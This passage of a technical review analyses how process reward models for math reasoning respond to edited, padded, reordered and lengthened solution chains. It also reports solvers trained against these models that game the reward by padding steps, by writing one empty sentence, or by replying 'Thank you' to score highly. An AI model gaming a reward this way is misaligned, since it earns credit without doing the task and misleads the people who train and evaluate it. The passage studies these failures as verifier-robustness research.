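The one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of chains that can fall far below the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. For Skywork, the mean change is −0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so a change of −0.8 lies 0.6 below the mean. At most 0.0625 / 0.4225, or about 15 percent, of the mismatched chains can have lost 0.8 or more, which is too few for reliable detection. Either the table or the text must be wrong about Skywork. The table also gives Skywork exactly the same mean and standard deviation for a swapped question as for a removed one, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

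Qwen's figures allow a wider range of score patterns. More than half of its scores could have stayed near the original while the rest fell by around two thirds, which would roughly match the mean and spread in the table and justify the statement that Qwen often misses a mismatch. Until someone recomputes the Skywork figures from the data, the experiment can't show which of the two PRMs is better at detecting that a solution belongs to another question.

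The results for changed numbers are clearer. This edit produced the largest drop for both PRMs, as it did when Xu and colleagues tested the smaller Skywork model. Qwen's score fell much more when only the question's numbers changed than when the whole question did. This may be because Qwen responds to contradictions. If the question now has nine pens at 8 dollars, "12 pens at 3 dollars" in the reasoning contradicts it directly. A question about notebooks doesn't mention pens, so the reasoning contradicts it less, and each line of arithmetic is still true.

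Qwen's training may have encouraged this. Solvers often miscopy a number but rarely answer an entirely different question, so the PRM's training data would have contained many examples of the first mistake and few of the second. If this guess is right, adding some deliberately mismatched chains to that data would remove most of the weakness.

### An assumption that does not change the answer

Adding an assumption is the edit closest to an ordinary reasoning error. In the paper's example, the edit inserts "assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" into a solution about remainders and leaves the calculation unchanged. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to count unwarranted assumptions as errors, so a verifier that judges steps by that standard should reject the solution even if its answer is right.

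Qwen's average score fell by 0.78, with a sharp spike of changes at −1 and a second cluster near zero. A caption in the appendix describes Qwen as missing these errors, which is too harsh, because at most about 21 percent of its scores can have fallen by less than 0.1. This limit comes from applying the same inequality as before to the other side of the mean. Some of those solutions may have been faulty from the start, or the added assumption may have been harmless.

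Skywork's average fell by only 0.15, and there are several possible reasons besides an inability to notice the error:

- Its score forecasts the final answer. In the pens chain, the assumption that each person buys at least three pens is false, since twelve pens aren't enough for that, but nothing later depends on it and the answer is still 6. A forecast of a correct answer should hardly change.
- Tiwari and colleagues used only the score of the last step. Skywork may have given the step with the assumption a low score and then recovered when the calculation continued normally.
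- Some of its original scores may have been low already.

An easy way to test the second explanation would be to look at Skywork's score on the edited step itself. *PRMBench* does something close to this by comparing a PRM's verdict on every step with a label. Song and colleagues started from fully correct solutions and built 6,216 cases, most with inserted errors. Their overall measure is based on how well a model separates faulty steps from sound ones. Qwen scored 65.5 on it and Skywork 65.1, while people scored 83.8. The models' scores are close partly because the benchmark also penalises accepting redundant steps, and Skywork did better on those. But Qwen's lead was still small on the categories that cover false and contradictory steps, at 71.0 to 68.5.

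The gap is much wider for errors that solvers make on their own. On ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues report an average score of 73.5 for Qwen and 42.1 for Skywork. The same company's team built both ProcessBench and the Qwen PRM, so the two may be based on similar definitions of an error, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 31-point difference. Skywork seems to be the weaker checker, though the drop of 0.15 probably exaggerates how weak it is, because the edit leaves the answer correct and the scoring rule uses only the end.

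### Rewording the solutions of a trained model

Tiwari and colleagues also used rewording to separate the part of a reward that came from style from the part that came from content. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, to maximise the score it received from the smaller Skywork PRM. Then they had the model solve problems from the 2025 examination, reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics, and scored both versions.

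The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it. Rewording the trained model's solutions brought the score down to 0.472. The share of the gain that went with style is therefore

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395,

or 43 percent. The reasoning behind the calculation is simple. If the PRM had raised the score because the mathematics was better, the mathematics would still be there after rewording, and so would the score.

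The remaining 57 percent, which the paper calls the content component, isn't evidence of better reasoning either, because accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4 percent. Whatever survived rewording and raised the PRM's scores could have been a longer chain of steps, more advanced methods, or plausible claims that the PRM couldn't check. The split separates wording from everything else, and the PRM's credit for either can be undeserved.

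The study also lacks a control for the 43 percent figure, because nobody reworded the untrained model's solutions. If GPT-4o's rewording lowers this PRM's scores in general, some of the 0.169 loss does not come from the style that training produced. If rewording lowered the untrained model's average by 0.05, for example, the loss specific to the trained model would be 0.119, and the share would fall to 30 percent.

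The PRM-BiasBench results may not settle this question. Rephrasing lowered Skywork's score by only 0.02, but that was the 7-billion-parameter model, and the smaller one provided the reward during training. The two may differ considerably in robustness. In separate experiments that optimised inputs directly against the PRMs, the smaller Skywork model was far easier to exploit. PRM-BiasBench also uses solutions from twelve ordinary models, while the trained model's solutions are mostly wrong attempts at hard competition problems.

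A language model that rewords a text also tends to make changes nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE*, using film reviews and a general reward model. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that the first letter changed from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so comparing originals with rewrites made it look as if the reward model gave reviews lower scores for opening with a vowel.

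They solved this by rewriting each text twice, the second time back to its original state, and comparing the two rewrites. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the effect of the correction cancels out. The estimated effect of the opening vowel was then close to zero, as it should be. The second rewrite of the review above also scored −5.6. The method assumes that the unintended changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the intended change.

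Here, that would mean rewording the trained model's solutions into plain language and then asking GPT-4o to put them back into the trained model's style. If the score returned to about 0.64, style would be the cause of the drop. If it stayed near 0.47, the more likely cause would be something GPT-4o changes whenever it edits, such as the layout or a muddled argument that it tidies up. Muddled arguments are a particular problem because it isn't clear what preserving a solution's logic means when the solution has little logic.

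Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, avoid the problem by rewriting text with eight fixed rules instead of a language model. Each rule removes one habit, such as repeated sentences, stock phrases or concluding summaries, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Because removing something useful should lower a score, they also scored each text with a second, stronger pair of reward models and counted only the reward that this pair didn't support. Their reward models score general answers to users, not mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the eight rules together accounted for between 6 and 30 percent of the unsupported reward, depending on the models.

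A free rewording can change too much and exaggerate the role of style, so the 43 percent figure for the smaller Skywork model could be too high. An estimate based on fixed rules could easily be too low, because it misses any habit that nobody wrote a rule for.

Another result from Wang and colleagues helps explain why rewording mattered so much more after training. When they only selected the highest-scoring answers from an untrained model, their rules explained little of the unsupported reward. The habits became important only as training reinforced them. Ordinary solutions contain few of the phrases that a PRM overvalues, so rewording these solutions removes very little. A solver trained on the PRM's scores has had thousands of chances to find those phrases. The small changes in PRM-BiasBench are therefore compatible with the large change after training, and a verifier that passes the PRM-BiasBench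 test can still be a poor source of reward.

### Are these PRMs fluency detectors?

The Qwen and Skywork PRMs must detect more than fluency, because their average scores fell by 0.85 and 0.45 respectively when the numbers in the question changed but the chain stayed the same. A PRM that detected only fluency would have given the unchanged chain the same score.

A weaker claim, that PRMs judge fluency and also match numbers between the chain and the question, could still be true. Number matching would explain a reaction to the changed numbers, but not Qwen's drop of 0.78 for the added assumption, where the question, the calculations and the answer all stayed the same.

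That drop may also have occurred because the added sentence is out of place, since a model that penalises odd interruptions would mark it down whether it was true or false. The edit that adds words is a partial control, because it lengthened steps and lowered Qwen's score by only 0.01, but it adds no new claims. A better control would insert a true and equally irrelevant sentence in the same position, such as "Noting that each person pays the same amount, we continue." If that sentence also lowered the score by 0.78, the interruption would be causing the drop, whereas little change would mean that the score depends on whether the assumption is justified.

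The verdict has more support for Skywork, because its scores changed little after a false assumption and the smaller model gave high scores to a solver that was nearly always wrong. But a model that predicts whether the final answer will be correct would also change its scores little when an error doesn't affect that answer. A fairer test would use a false assumption that leads to a wrong answer.

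In a 2025 abstract introducing PRM-BiasBench, Tiwari and colleagues claimed more modestly that PRMs "can overlook logical errors" when the text stays fluent. The edited solutions support that claim. The stronger wording rests mainly on the training experiments, in which the two PRMs failed differently. A solver trained on Qwen's scores stopped doing mathematics and wrote only a single opening sentence, which contained no errors and received full marks. This failure has little to do with fluency. Qwen's score penalises wrong steps, and the solver learned to avoid the penalty by taking no mathematical steps.

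## Reordering and padding the steps

*EST-PRM* changes the number or order of the steps, whereas the edits in PRM-BiasBench changed only their wording. It adds redundant steps to a chain, or rearranges the steps without moving any of them ahead of a step it depends on, and measures how the scores of five PRMs change. The effects varied widely between PRMs. For one of them, reordering reduced the correlation between its scores and correctness by 40 percent. Some of these losses suggest shortcuts, but others may come from how the study combines step scores and could appear even with a perfect checker.

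### The chains and the three changes

A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote five chains for each of 1,000 problems from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench. In half of the chains, the same model inserted an error near the middle and carried it through to a wrong final answer. Reviewers found that 98 percent of the 200 faulty chains they read had kept the original style, so style alone would rarely reveal the error. After the team removed unusable chains, 4,687 remained. A chain counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer.

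The pens chain used so far has only one valid order, because each line uses the result of the line before. Suppose instead that someone buys twelve pens at 3 dollars each and four erasers at 2 dollars each, and the problem is to find the total cost.

| Version | Chain |
|---|---|
| Original | 12 × 3 = 36; 4 × 2 = 8; 36 + 8 = 44 |
| Padded | 12 × 3 = 36; to restate, the pens cost 36 dollars; 4 × 2 = 8; 36 + 8 = 44 |
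| Reordered | 4 × 2 = 8; 12 × 3 = 36; 36 + 8 = 44 |
| Confidence words added | Clearly, 12 × 3 = 36; obviously, 4 × 2 = 8; trivially, 36 + 8 = 44 |

All three changes are meant to preserve the label. The study finds a permitted order by tracking where a chain defines and uses each variable. It then reverses the steps as far as the dependencies allow, or moves the PRM's highest-scoring step towards the front or the back.

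The study also planned two controls, one that inserts neutral filler and one that reorders the steps at random, ignoring dependencies. For comparison with the PRMs, it includes an LLM judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answers 1 if every step is correct and 0 if there is a flaw anywhere.

### Two measures that can come apart

S is a chain's score before the change, S′ is its score afterwards, and Y is its label (1 for correct, 0 for faulty). The first measure is the fall in correlation between score and label, ρ(S, Y) − ρ(S′, Y), where ρ is the Pearson correlation. The second is the share of chains whose score rises by more than 10 percent (S′ > 1.1 × S).

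Multiplying every score by 1.2 would push every chain over the 10 percent threshold but leave the correlation unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Lowering only the correct chains' scores would reduce the correlation without raising any score.

The second measure also has a ceiling effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score above 0.91 can't rise by 10 percent, so the measure mostly picks up chains that started with low scores. For a good PRM, these are mainly the faulty chains.

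| Verifier | Original correlation | Fall after padding | Fall after reordering | Scores up over 10% after padding | Scores up over 10% after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
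| Llama 3 judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | Not reported | Not reported |

Correlation fell most with reordering for Math-Shepherd and Skywork, and with padding for Qwen and DeepSeek. Confidence words had little effect on correlation, lowering it by at most 0.020 for any verifier, although they raised 13.9 percent of Qwen's scores by more than 10 percent.

RLHFlow's correlation was low to begin with, so it had little room to fall, which makes the model look robust in the table. The low original figure is odd, because Zhang and colleagues found an RLHFlow PRM only slightly worse than Math-Shepherd on ProcessBench, at 26.6 against 31.5. The study may have used an unsuitable method to interpret the model's scores. The small share of rising scores could also be a ceiling effect. Song and colleagues found that an RLHFlow PRM accepted 95 percent of sound steps but rejected only 13 percent of faulty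 ones. If nearly every step scores high, few chains have scores that can rise by 10 percent.

### What padding does to an average

*EST-PRM* scores a chain by the mean of its step scores for all five PRMs, which makes the effect of padding easy to calculate. Take k steps with an average score of r, and add m restatements with an average score of q. If the original steps keep their scores, the new mean is

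(kr + mq) / (k + m).

Subtracting r gives the change:

m(q − r) / (k + m).

Padding therefore raises the mean exactly when the restatements score higher on average than the original steps. If four steps average 0.7 and two restatements score 0.9 each, the new mean is (2.8 + 1.8) / 6 = 0.767. This is a rise of 9.5 percent, which would just miss the threshold. A third restatement at 0.9 would raise the mean to 0.786, and the chain would then pass the threshold.

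Other ways of combining the scores give different results. Suppose the four original steps score 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and both restatements come before the last step.

| Rule | Before padding | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.700 | 0.767 |
| Minimum | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Product | 0.170 | 0.138 |
| Last step | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Only the mean goes up, so the figure of 47.6 percent is a result for Qwen combined with averaging. It is little evidence of how Qwen performs under the rules that other studies use. Zhang and colleagues multiplied its step scores, and Tiwari and colleagues took the lowest. *EST-PRM* doesn't test whether padding could still raise a chain's score under either rule by changing how Qwen scores the original steps that follow. This is possible because a PRM scores each step based on everything before it.

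Averaging doesn't fully explain the falls in correlation either. If every chain had the same number of steps and received the same number of restatements with the same score, padding would shrink the differences between the means by the same factor, and the correlation wouldn't change. It falls only when padding affects chains unevenly. This can happen when chains differ in length, because two extra steps change the mean of a short chain more than that of a long one. Qwen's correlation fell by 0.108 on GSM8K, where chains are shorter, compared with 0.089 overall.

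A more worrying source would be restatements that score well even when they repeat an error. If the first line of the shopping chain read 12 × 3 = 46, a restatement that the pens cost 46 dollars would agree with the line before it but still be false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels the whole chain up to each step. Once the chain contains an error, it still contains that error after more steps are added, so by this standard a restatement after the error should score low.

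Evenly spread padding would not raise a solution's mean score under a perfect PRM that followed this standard. If only the first two of four steps are sound, the solution's mean score is 0.5. Adding one restatement before the error and one after it makes three of six steps sound, so the mean stays at 0.5.

Qwen probably learned little about such restatements in training, because Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first faulty one from their training data. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) warns that PRMs can give too much credit to plausible but incorrect steps. If Qwen scores a restatement by how well it agrees with the text just before it, it is using a shortcut, which would explain why so many scores rose. Comparing the scores of restatements before and after the error would test whether it does this.

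Padding raised some of Math-Shepherd's scores and lowered others. The model's average score fell by 0.027, yet 22.4 percent of scores rose by more than 10 percent. The formula predicts this if restatements get middling scores, because they then pull high-scoring chains down and low-scoring chains up.

Whether a verifier should ignore padding depends on what its score is for. Song and colleagues count redundant steps as faults in PRMBench. People scored 80.2 at detecting them, while Qwen scored 49.0 and Math-Shepherd 44.0, about the same as random judging or worse. A PRM that did well on this part of PRMBench would give a padded chain a lower score, even if the chain was correct. *EST-PRM* would then record a score change not justified by the chain's correctness.

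### When order should matter to a checker

A step can only be judged together with the steps it relies on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) calls these steps its premises and defines them as the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. In the shopping chain, the premises of 36 + 8 = 44 are 12 × 3 = 36 and 4 × 2 = 8, neither of which relies on an earlier step.

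If a checker judges each step using only the question and that step's premises, reordering the steps can't change any verdict as long as every premise still comes before the steps that use it. The mean, minimum and product of the step scores also stay the same. Mukherjee and colleagues found that language models' accuracy at identifying errors was 6 to 16 percentage points higher when they checked steps this way.

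PRMs, by contrast, usually score a step after taking in the whole chain up to that point, including unrelated steps. Under the standard in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, the order of the steps therefore affects even a perfect PRM's scores. The table shows its scores for a faulty version of the shopping chain, where 1 means the chain is sound so far and 0 means it already contains an error.

| Order of the steps | Step scores | Mean | Minimum |
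|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 46; 4 × 2 = 8; 46 + 8 = 54 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 2 = 8; 12 × 3 = 46; 46 + 8 = 54 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The mean rises from 0 to 0.33 because the error comes one step later, not because the PRM has used a shortcut or scored a step incorrectly. Reordering a correct chain doesn't change its mean, since every step gets a 1 in any permitted order.

The same thing happens with PRMs that forecast the final answer, such as Math-Shepherd and Skywork. Their forecast should be high until the error appears and low afterwards, so its average over the steps depends on when the error appears. These two PRMs lost the most from reordering, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

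The fairest test of whether a PRM wrongly depends on order would therefore use only correct chains, or score faulty ones by their lowest step. *EST-PRM* plots Math-Shepherd's scores before and after reordering, and the distribution for correct chains stays roughly the same. Any change in those chains' scores would clearly be a fault, so Math-Shepherd seems to do quite well here, though a distribution can stay stable while individual scores move in opposite directions.

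There is some evidence that an error's position also affects how well PRMs detect it. Song and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd detected errors better the later they came in a chain, while proprietary language models used as judges did about equally well throughout. But different errors occurred at different positions in their data, so the late ones may have been easier to detect. Moving the same error to different positions, as *EST-PRM* does, is a better way to test the effect of position, but that study doesn't report results by the error's final position.

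### Noise or higher scores for faulty chains

*EST-PRM* explains the loss under reordering as noise. Suppose reordering adds a random amount η to each score, so that S′ = S + η, and η is unrelated to both the original score and correctness. The covariance between score and correctness then stays the same, but the variance of the scores grows from σ² to σ² + τ², where τ² is the variance of η. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the new correlation is

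ρ′ = ρσ / √(σ² + τ²).

Rearranging gives the amount of noise needed for a given fall:

τ² / σ² = (ρ / ρ′)² − 1.

Math-Shepherd's correlation fell from 0.381 to 0.229. For noise to explain this drop, its variance would have to be about 1.8 times that of the original scores, since (0.381 / 0.229)² − 1 ≈ 1.8. The standard deviation of the scores would then grow by about two thirds. Comparing the standard deviation before and after reordering would test this directly.

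There are good reasons to doubt the explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score near 1 has little room to rise and a score near 0 has little room to fall, so large changes can't be unrelated to the original score. More directly, *EST-PRM* describes the plot of Math-Shepherd's scores as exactly what the noise formula predicts, but the plot shows the faulty chains' scores rising while the correct chains' scores stay the same. A change that raises only the faulty chains' scores is related to correctness, and it reduces the covariance that the formula assumes to be constant.

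A modest rise in the faulty chains' scores could explain the whole drop in correlation, from 0.381 to 0.229, without any added noise. If half the chains are correct, the correlation equals the discrimination gap divided by twice the standard deviation of all the scores, so a correlation of 0.381 means a gap of 0.76 standard deviations. If the spread within each group stayed the same, the faulty chains' scores would have to rise by about a third of a standard deviation to lower the correlation to 0.229. The average over all chains would then rise by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The study reports an average rise of 0.021, which would match if the original standard deviation was about 0.13, a plausible value for scores averaged over several steps.

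The plot may not be fully reliable, however. *EST-PRM* describes the correct and faulty chains as well separated before reordering, but the two groups are only 0.76 standard deviations apart, so they overlap heavily.

Which explanation is right matters for training. Random noise makes a reward less informative, but a solver can't easily learn to exploit it. If certain orders reliably raise the scores of wrong solutions, a solver can learn to use them. The effect of a later error, described above, could explain some of the rise. It would raise the mean when a sound step moves ahead of the error and lower it when a sound step moves behind. Separate results for each kind of reordering would show how much this effect contributes.

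### Reorderings that broke the chain

Reordering made some chains invalid. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered chains and found that 11.3 percent of the reordered ones were invalid, compared with 3.6 percent of the padded ones and 1.1 percent of those with confidence words. A good verifier should lower its score for a chain that uses a result before deriving it.

*EST-PRM* reports filtering out the invalid chains, but it probably didn't remove all of them. If the rate in the sample held for all 5,000 original chains, about 565 reordered chains would be invalid. The study dropped only 313 chains in total, some of them because a program couldn't read them.

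As a rough estimate, suppose half the chains are correct, reordering breaks 11.3 percent of those, and none of the broken ones are removed. If a perfect checker rejected every broken chain, its correlation with the original labels would drop from 1 to 0.89. Qwen's correlation fell by 8 percent under reordering, so rightly rejecting broken chains could explain the entire drop. Math-Shepherd's correlation fell by 40 percent and its average score rose, so broken chains can't be the main explanation for its drop.

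A better method for finding dependencies would reduce the problem. Tracking variables works poorly on word problems, where chains often pass on plain numbers, such as the 36 in the shopping chain. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked language models to identify premises, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model found 97.6 percent of those in GSM8K solutions, though about a fifth of the premises it named were wrong. That balance of errors suits reordering, because a missed premise can lead to an invalid order, while a false one only rules out a valid order.

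### A control without a result

*EST-PRM* lists two controls, random reordering that ignores dependencies and neutral filler, but gives no result for the reordering. It reports the filler control for Math-Shepherd only. Filler reduced the correlation by 0.012, and the paper calls this reduction statistically insignificant, although the margin of error it gives is only 0.005.

Math-Shepherd lost 0.128 with restatements, about ten times as much as with filler, so something about restating earlier steps must matter beyond the added text. Comparing filler with reordering, which caused a loss of 0.152, is less useful. Filler leaves the original steps in order, so the comparison can't show whether Math-Shepherd responds to the particular orders used in the study or to any unfamiliar order.

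Random reordering would help with that. If Math-Shepherd also dropped by about 0.15 under random reordering, the PRM would be reacting to rearrangement in general, with no extra penalty for breaking the logic. A much bigger change, with the scores of correct chains falling sharply, would suggest that it distinguishes a harmless rearrangement from one that leaves steps without support. Interpreting such a result also requires knowing what a freely shuffled chain still contains, which a later section discusses.

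### The judge that barely moved

The Llama 3 judge lost at most 0.014 of its correlation under any of the three changes. A language model that judges the whole chain may be less sensitive to these changes than a PRM, but the difference could also come from the scoring. The PRM scores are averages, which an extra step almost always shifts slightly, while the judge gives a single yes-or-no verdict, which either flips or stays the same. Scoring the PRMs by their lowest-scoring step, with a cut-off for acceptance, would make the comparison fairer.

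The judge could also be solving each problem itself and comparing final answers, without reading the steps. Padding, reordering and adding confidence words are all designed to preserve the final answer, so they wouldn't change such a judge's scores. Every chain labelled faulty ends in a wrong answer, so its scores would also agree with the labels whenever it solved the problem correctly. Stability in this test therefore isn't evidence that the judge checks the steps unless the test also includes chains that reach the right answer through a faulty step.

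### Padding that arises in training

A solver can learn to pad its own reasoning if its reward encourages it. In one experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40 percent of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up the rest. The reward and the average number of steps both rose steadily during training. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a similar problem with a verifier that checked whether each sentence was faithful to a source text. The solver learned to earn high rewards by writing correct sentences that added nothing.

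How the reward combines step scores also affects what the solver learns. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that summing rewards over the steps encouraged a solver to write more steps of general thinking and fewer that worked on the solution. With a different calculation, which penalised responses with more steps more heavily, the solver put everything into a single very long step. In the most extreme case, it wrote only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". The PRM gave these replies high scores because it scores each step from the text so far and can't take into account that nothing will follow. Tiwari and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse in a solver trained on Qwen's scores, which stopped after one sentence.

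One remedy is to penalise repetition directly. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one and treats the later sentence as redundant if the two are very close and the verifier has accepted it. This would catch many restatements, but it wouldn't detect reordered steps.

*EST-PRM* tried more general defences on Math-Shepherd, with limited success. The best one took the lower of the PRM's score and the judge's score, and flagged a chain if the result was still more than 10 percent above the PRM's score for the original. It caught 34 percent of reordered chains and 19 percent of padded ones, with false alarms on about 5 percent of unaltered chains. It also needs the original chain for comparison, which a developer won't have when the solver wrote the padding. A defence based only on detecting unusual scores caught none of the altered chains, because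 their scores were within the normal range.

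## Length and formatting as cues

A reasoning chain gets longer when it has more steps or more words per step. Either can change a verifier's score, even though neither makes the reasoning more correct.

Researchers had already found that longer answers tend to get higher scores from reward models that predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between score and length on three data sets. They then trained a chatbot with a reward based only on length. On one data set, its answers beat those of the untrained chatbot in 56 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent for a chatbot trained with the real reward model. A longer answer to an open question may well be more helpful, so some of the preference for length could be justified. But extra words don't make a step such as 12 × 3 = 36 more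 correct, so they shouldn't raise the score a verifier gives it.

### Longer steps with the same content

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025; not the ProcessBench team) tested PRMs for length bias. They lengthened the steps of existing solutions by repeating the text within each step or by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it in more words. They kept the number of steps the same and instructed DeepSeek-V3 not to correct any mistakes. In a manual check of 300 rewritten pairs, 95.3 percent kept their original meaning.

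The team scored both versions with the same PRM and plotted the scores against length. The longer steps consistently scored higher. This is direct evidence of a shortcut, because the content was the same. The plot doesn't give an average change, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### How CoLD corrects the score

CoLD is also the name of the team's correction method. It has three parts: a fixed penalty for length, a second model called the bias estimator, and a way of training that model together with the PRM. In slightly simplified notation, the corrected score of a step is

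r\*(x) = r(x) · b(x) − c · b(x) − α · ℓ(x).

Here x is the question and the chain up to that step, and the terms are as follows:

- **r(x)** is the PRM's score, between 0 and 1.
- **b(x)** is the bias estimator's output, also between 0 and 1. It is meant to capture length and wordy style but not meaning. To hide the meaning, CoLD adds noise to the estimator's input, shifting each token's number in the vocabulary by up to five places. This scrambles the words but keeps the length.
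- **c** sets how strongly the method corrects for the estimated bias.
- **ℓ(x)** is the length of the step in tokens, and **α** is the penalty per token.

The product r(x) · b(x) represents the score with the bias included. CoLD subtracts the other two terms, which approximate the score the step would get for its length alone.

Grouping the first two terms gives b(x) · (r(x) − c) − α · ℓ(x). If c is 1.1, r(x) − c is always negative, so a higher bias estimate always lowers the score. If c is 0.7, a higher bias estimate raises the score for any step whose PRM score r(x) is above 0.7. The table shows this with invented numbers and α = 0.0001.

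| Step | r | b | Tokens | Corrected score, c = 1.1 | Corrected score, c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.90 | 0.30 | 30 | −0.063 | 0.057 |
| Wordy | 0.95 | 0.50 | 80 | −0.083 | 0.117 |

The concise step scores higher with c = 1.1, but the wordy one scores higher with c = 0.7. Zheng and colleagues recommend 1.1 as a general setting, although 0.7 gave the best accuracy for one of their three solvers. At 0.7, the formula is hard to interpret as simply subtracting a length bonus.

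Joint training adds two terms to the usual loss on correctness labels. If ρ_r is the correlation between the PRM's score and step length, and ρ_b is the same correlation for the bias estimator, the terms are

0.1 · ρ_r² − 0.5 · ρ_b².

Lowering this loss reduces any correlation between the PRM's scores and length, while making the estimator's output correlate more with length. But some correlation in the PRM's scores may be justified. If long steps in the training data contain more errors, even a perfect checker's scores will correlate with length, and the loss will penalise them. Penalising the difference in score between a step and its lengthened copy would target the bias more directly, because the two have the same content.

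### What the correction gained

For each question, the PRM selected one of 16 candidates, eight original solutions and eight lengthened versions, based on each one's lowest step score. The table shows results for a PRM the team trained on human labels, before and after the full CoLD treatment. GSM-Plus is a collection of altered GSM8K problems. Length is the average number of tokens in the selected solutions.

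| Solver | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 length | GSM-Plus accuracy | GSM-Plus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 44.8 → 49.2% | 556 → 313 | 71.0 → 73.8% | 325 → 203 |
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 37.0 → 37.2% | 555 → 376 | 59.5 → 61.4% | 336 → 239 |
| MuggleMath 13B | 30.4 → 31.4% | 411 → 309 | 59.1 → 60.3% | 288 → 243 |

With a stronger solver, Qwen3-Next-80B, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 85.2 to 90.4 percent. CoLD can also correct an existing PRM without retraining it. On Llama's MATH500 solutions, this raised accuracy from 45.0 to 49.0 percent for Zhang and colleagues' Qwen PRM and from 46.4 to 47.2 percent for Math-Shepherd. But with MetaMath-Mistral's solutions, accuracy for EurusPRM fell from 43.2 to 42.0 percent.

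The large drop in length is less impressive than it looks, because every lengthened solution has a shorter version with nearly the same content, and a very small penalty is enough to make the shorter one score higher. At α = 0.0001, the setting with the best results, 100 extra tokens lower a solution's score by only 0.01. Removing only this penalty from CoLD still raised the average length of the selected MATH500 solutions for Llama from 313 to 495 tokens, while accuracy fell by just one point.

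The gain in accuracy is harder to explain, because the twins normally have the same final answer. If lengthening raised every score equally, the PRM would pick the longer twin of the solution it would have picked anyway, and accuracy wouldn't change. Length bias can reduce accuracy in this test only if some wrong solutions gain more from their length than the right ones.

A preference for short solutions can't fully explain CoLD's results, even if short solutions are more often right. At α = 0.1 the length penalty outweighs the rest of the formula, so the method roughly picks the solution whose longest step is shortest. Accuracy on Llama's MATH500 solutions then drops to 38.8 percent. Adding a small length penalty to the original PRM, without the estimator, didn't clearly help either. The paper reports its accuracy on the same solutions as 44.8 percent in one table and 43.2 percent in another,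 compared with 44.8 percent with no correction.

Joint training may also have made the PRM better at finding errors. The jointly trained PRM scored 60.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels. The team's own PRM before the correction would be a closer comparison. Repeating the selection test with 16 original solutions and no lengthened copies would also help, since a verifier normally chooses among unaltered solutions.

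### Three results that seem to conflict

CoLD's finding seems to contradict that of PRM-BiasBench, where extra words hardly changed the scores. In *EST-PRM*, however, extra steps raised many of the scores. The three tests differ in what was lengthened and how the step scores were combined.

| Test | What grew | Score for the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLD | Words per step | Lowest step, when selecting solutions | Longer steps scored higher |
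| PRM-BiasBench | Words per step | Lowest step (Qwen) or last step (Skywork) | Average change of −0.01 (Qwen) and −0.03 (Skywork) |
| EST-PRM | Number of steps | Mean of the steps | Between 1.9 and 47.6 percent of scores rose by more than a tenth, depending on the PRM |

The *EST-PRM* result is the easiest to reconcile with the others, because averaging step scores can raise the score of a solution with extra steps even if the PRM has no preference for wordy steps. CoLD uses the lowest step score instead, which extra steps cannot raise.

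CoLD and PRM-BiasBench both increased the number of words per step, so their results conflict more directly. The most likely reason is that scores in PRM-BiasBench had little room to rise, since Qwen's original scores there averaged at least 0.85. Many of the solutions in CoLD were wrong, and wordiness could raise their low scores much further. This would also explain how length bias reduced accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues could test this explanation with their existing data by reporting the effect of extra words separately for solutions with low and high original scores.

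How the text is lengthened may also matter. Half of CoLD's method is plain repetition, which PRM-BiasBench doesn't include. A PRM's score might not change when a sentence is wordy but might rise when a calculation is repeated, as if the repetition were a second confirmation.

The PRMs also differ in how much they favour length, and CoLD's evidence of this bias is weaker for some than for others. Qwen selected solutions averaging 595 tokens from Llama's MATH500 solutions, but this doesn't prove that it prefers longer ones, because Zheng and colleagues don't give the average length of all the candidates. If the originals averaged 400 tokens and the lengthened versions were twice as long, a PRM with no length preference would also select solutions averaging about 600. Math-Shepherd selected solutions averaging 459 tokens from the same candidates, so it favoured length less than Qwen did. This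 fits *EST-PRM*, where padding raised far more of Qwen's scores than of Math-Shepherd's.

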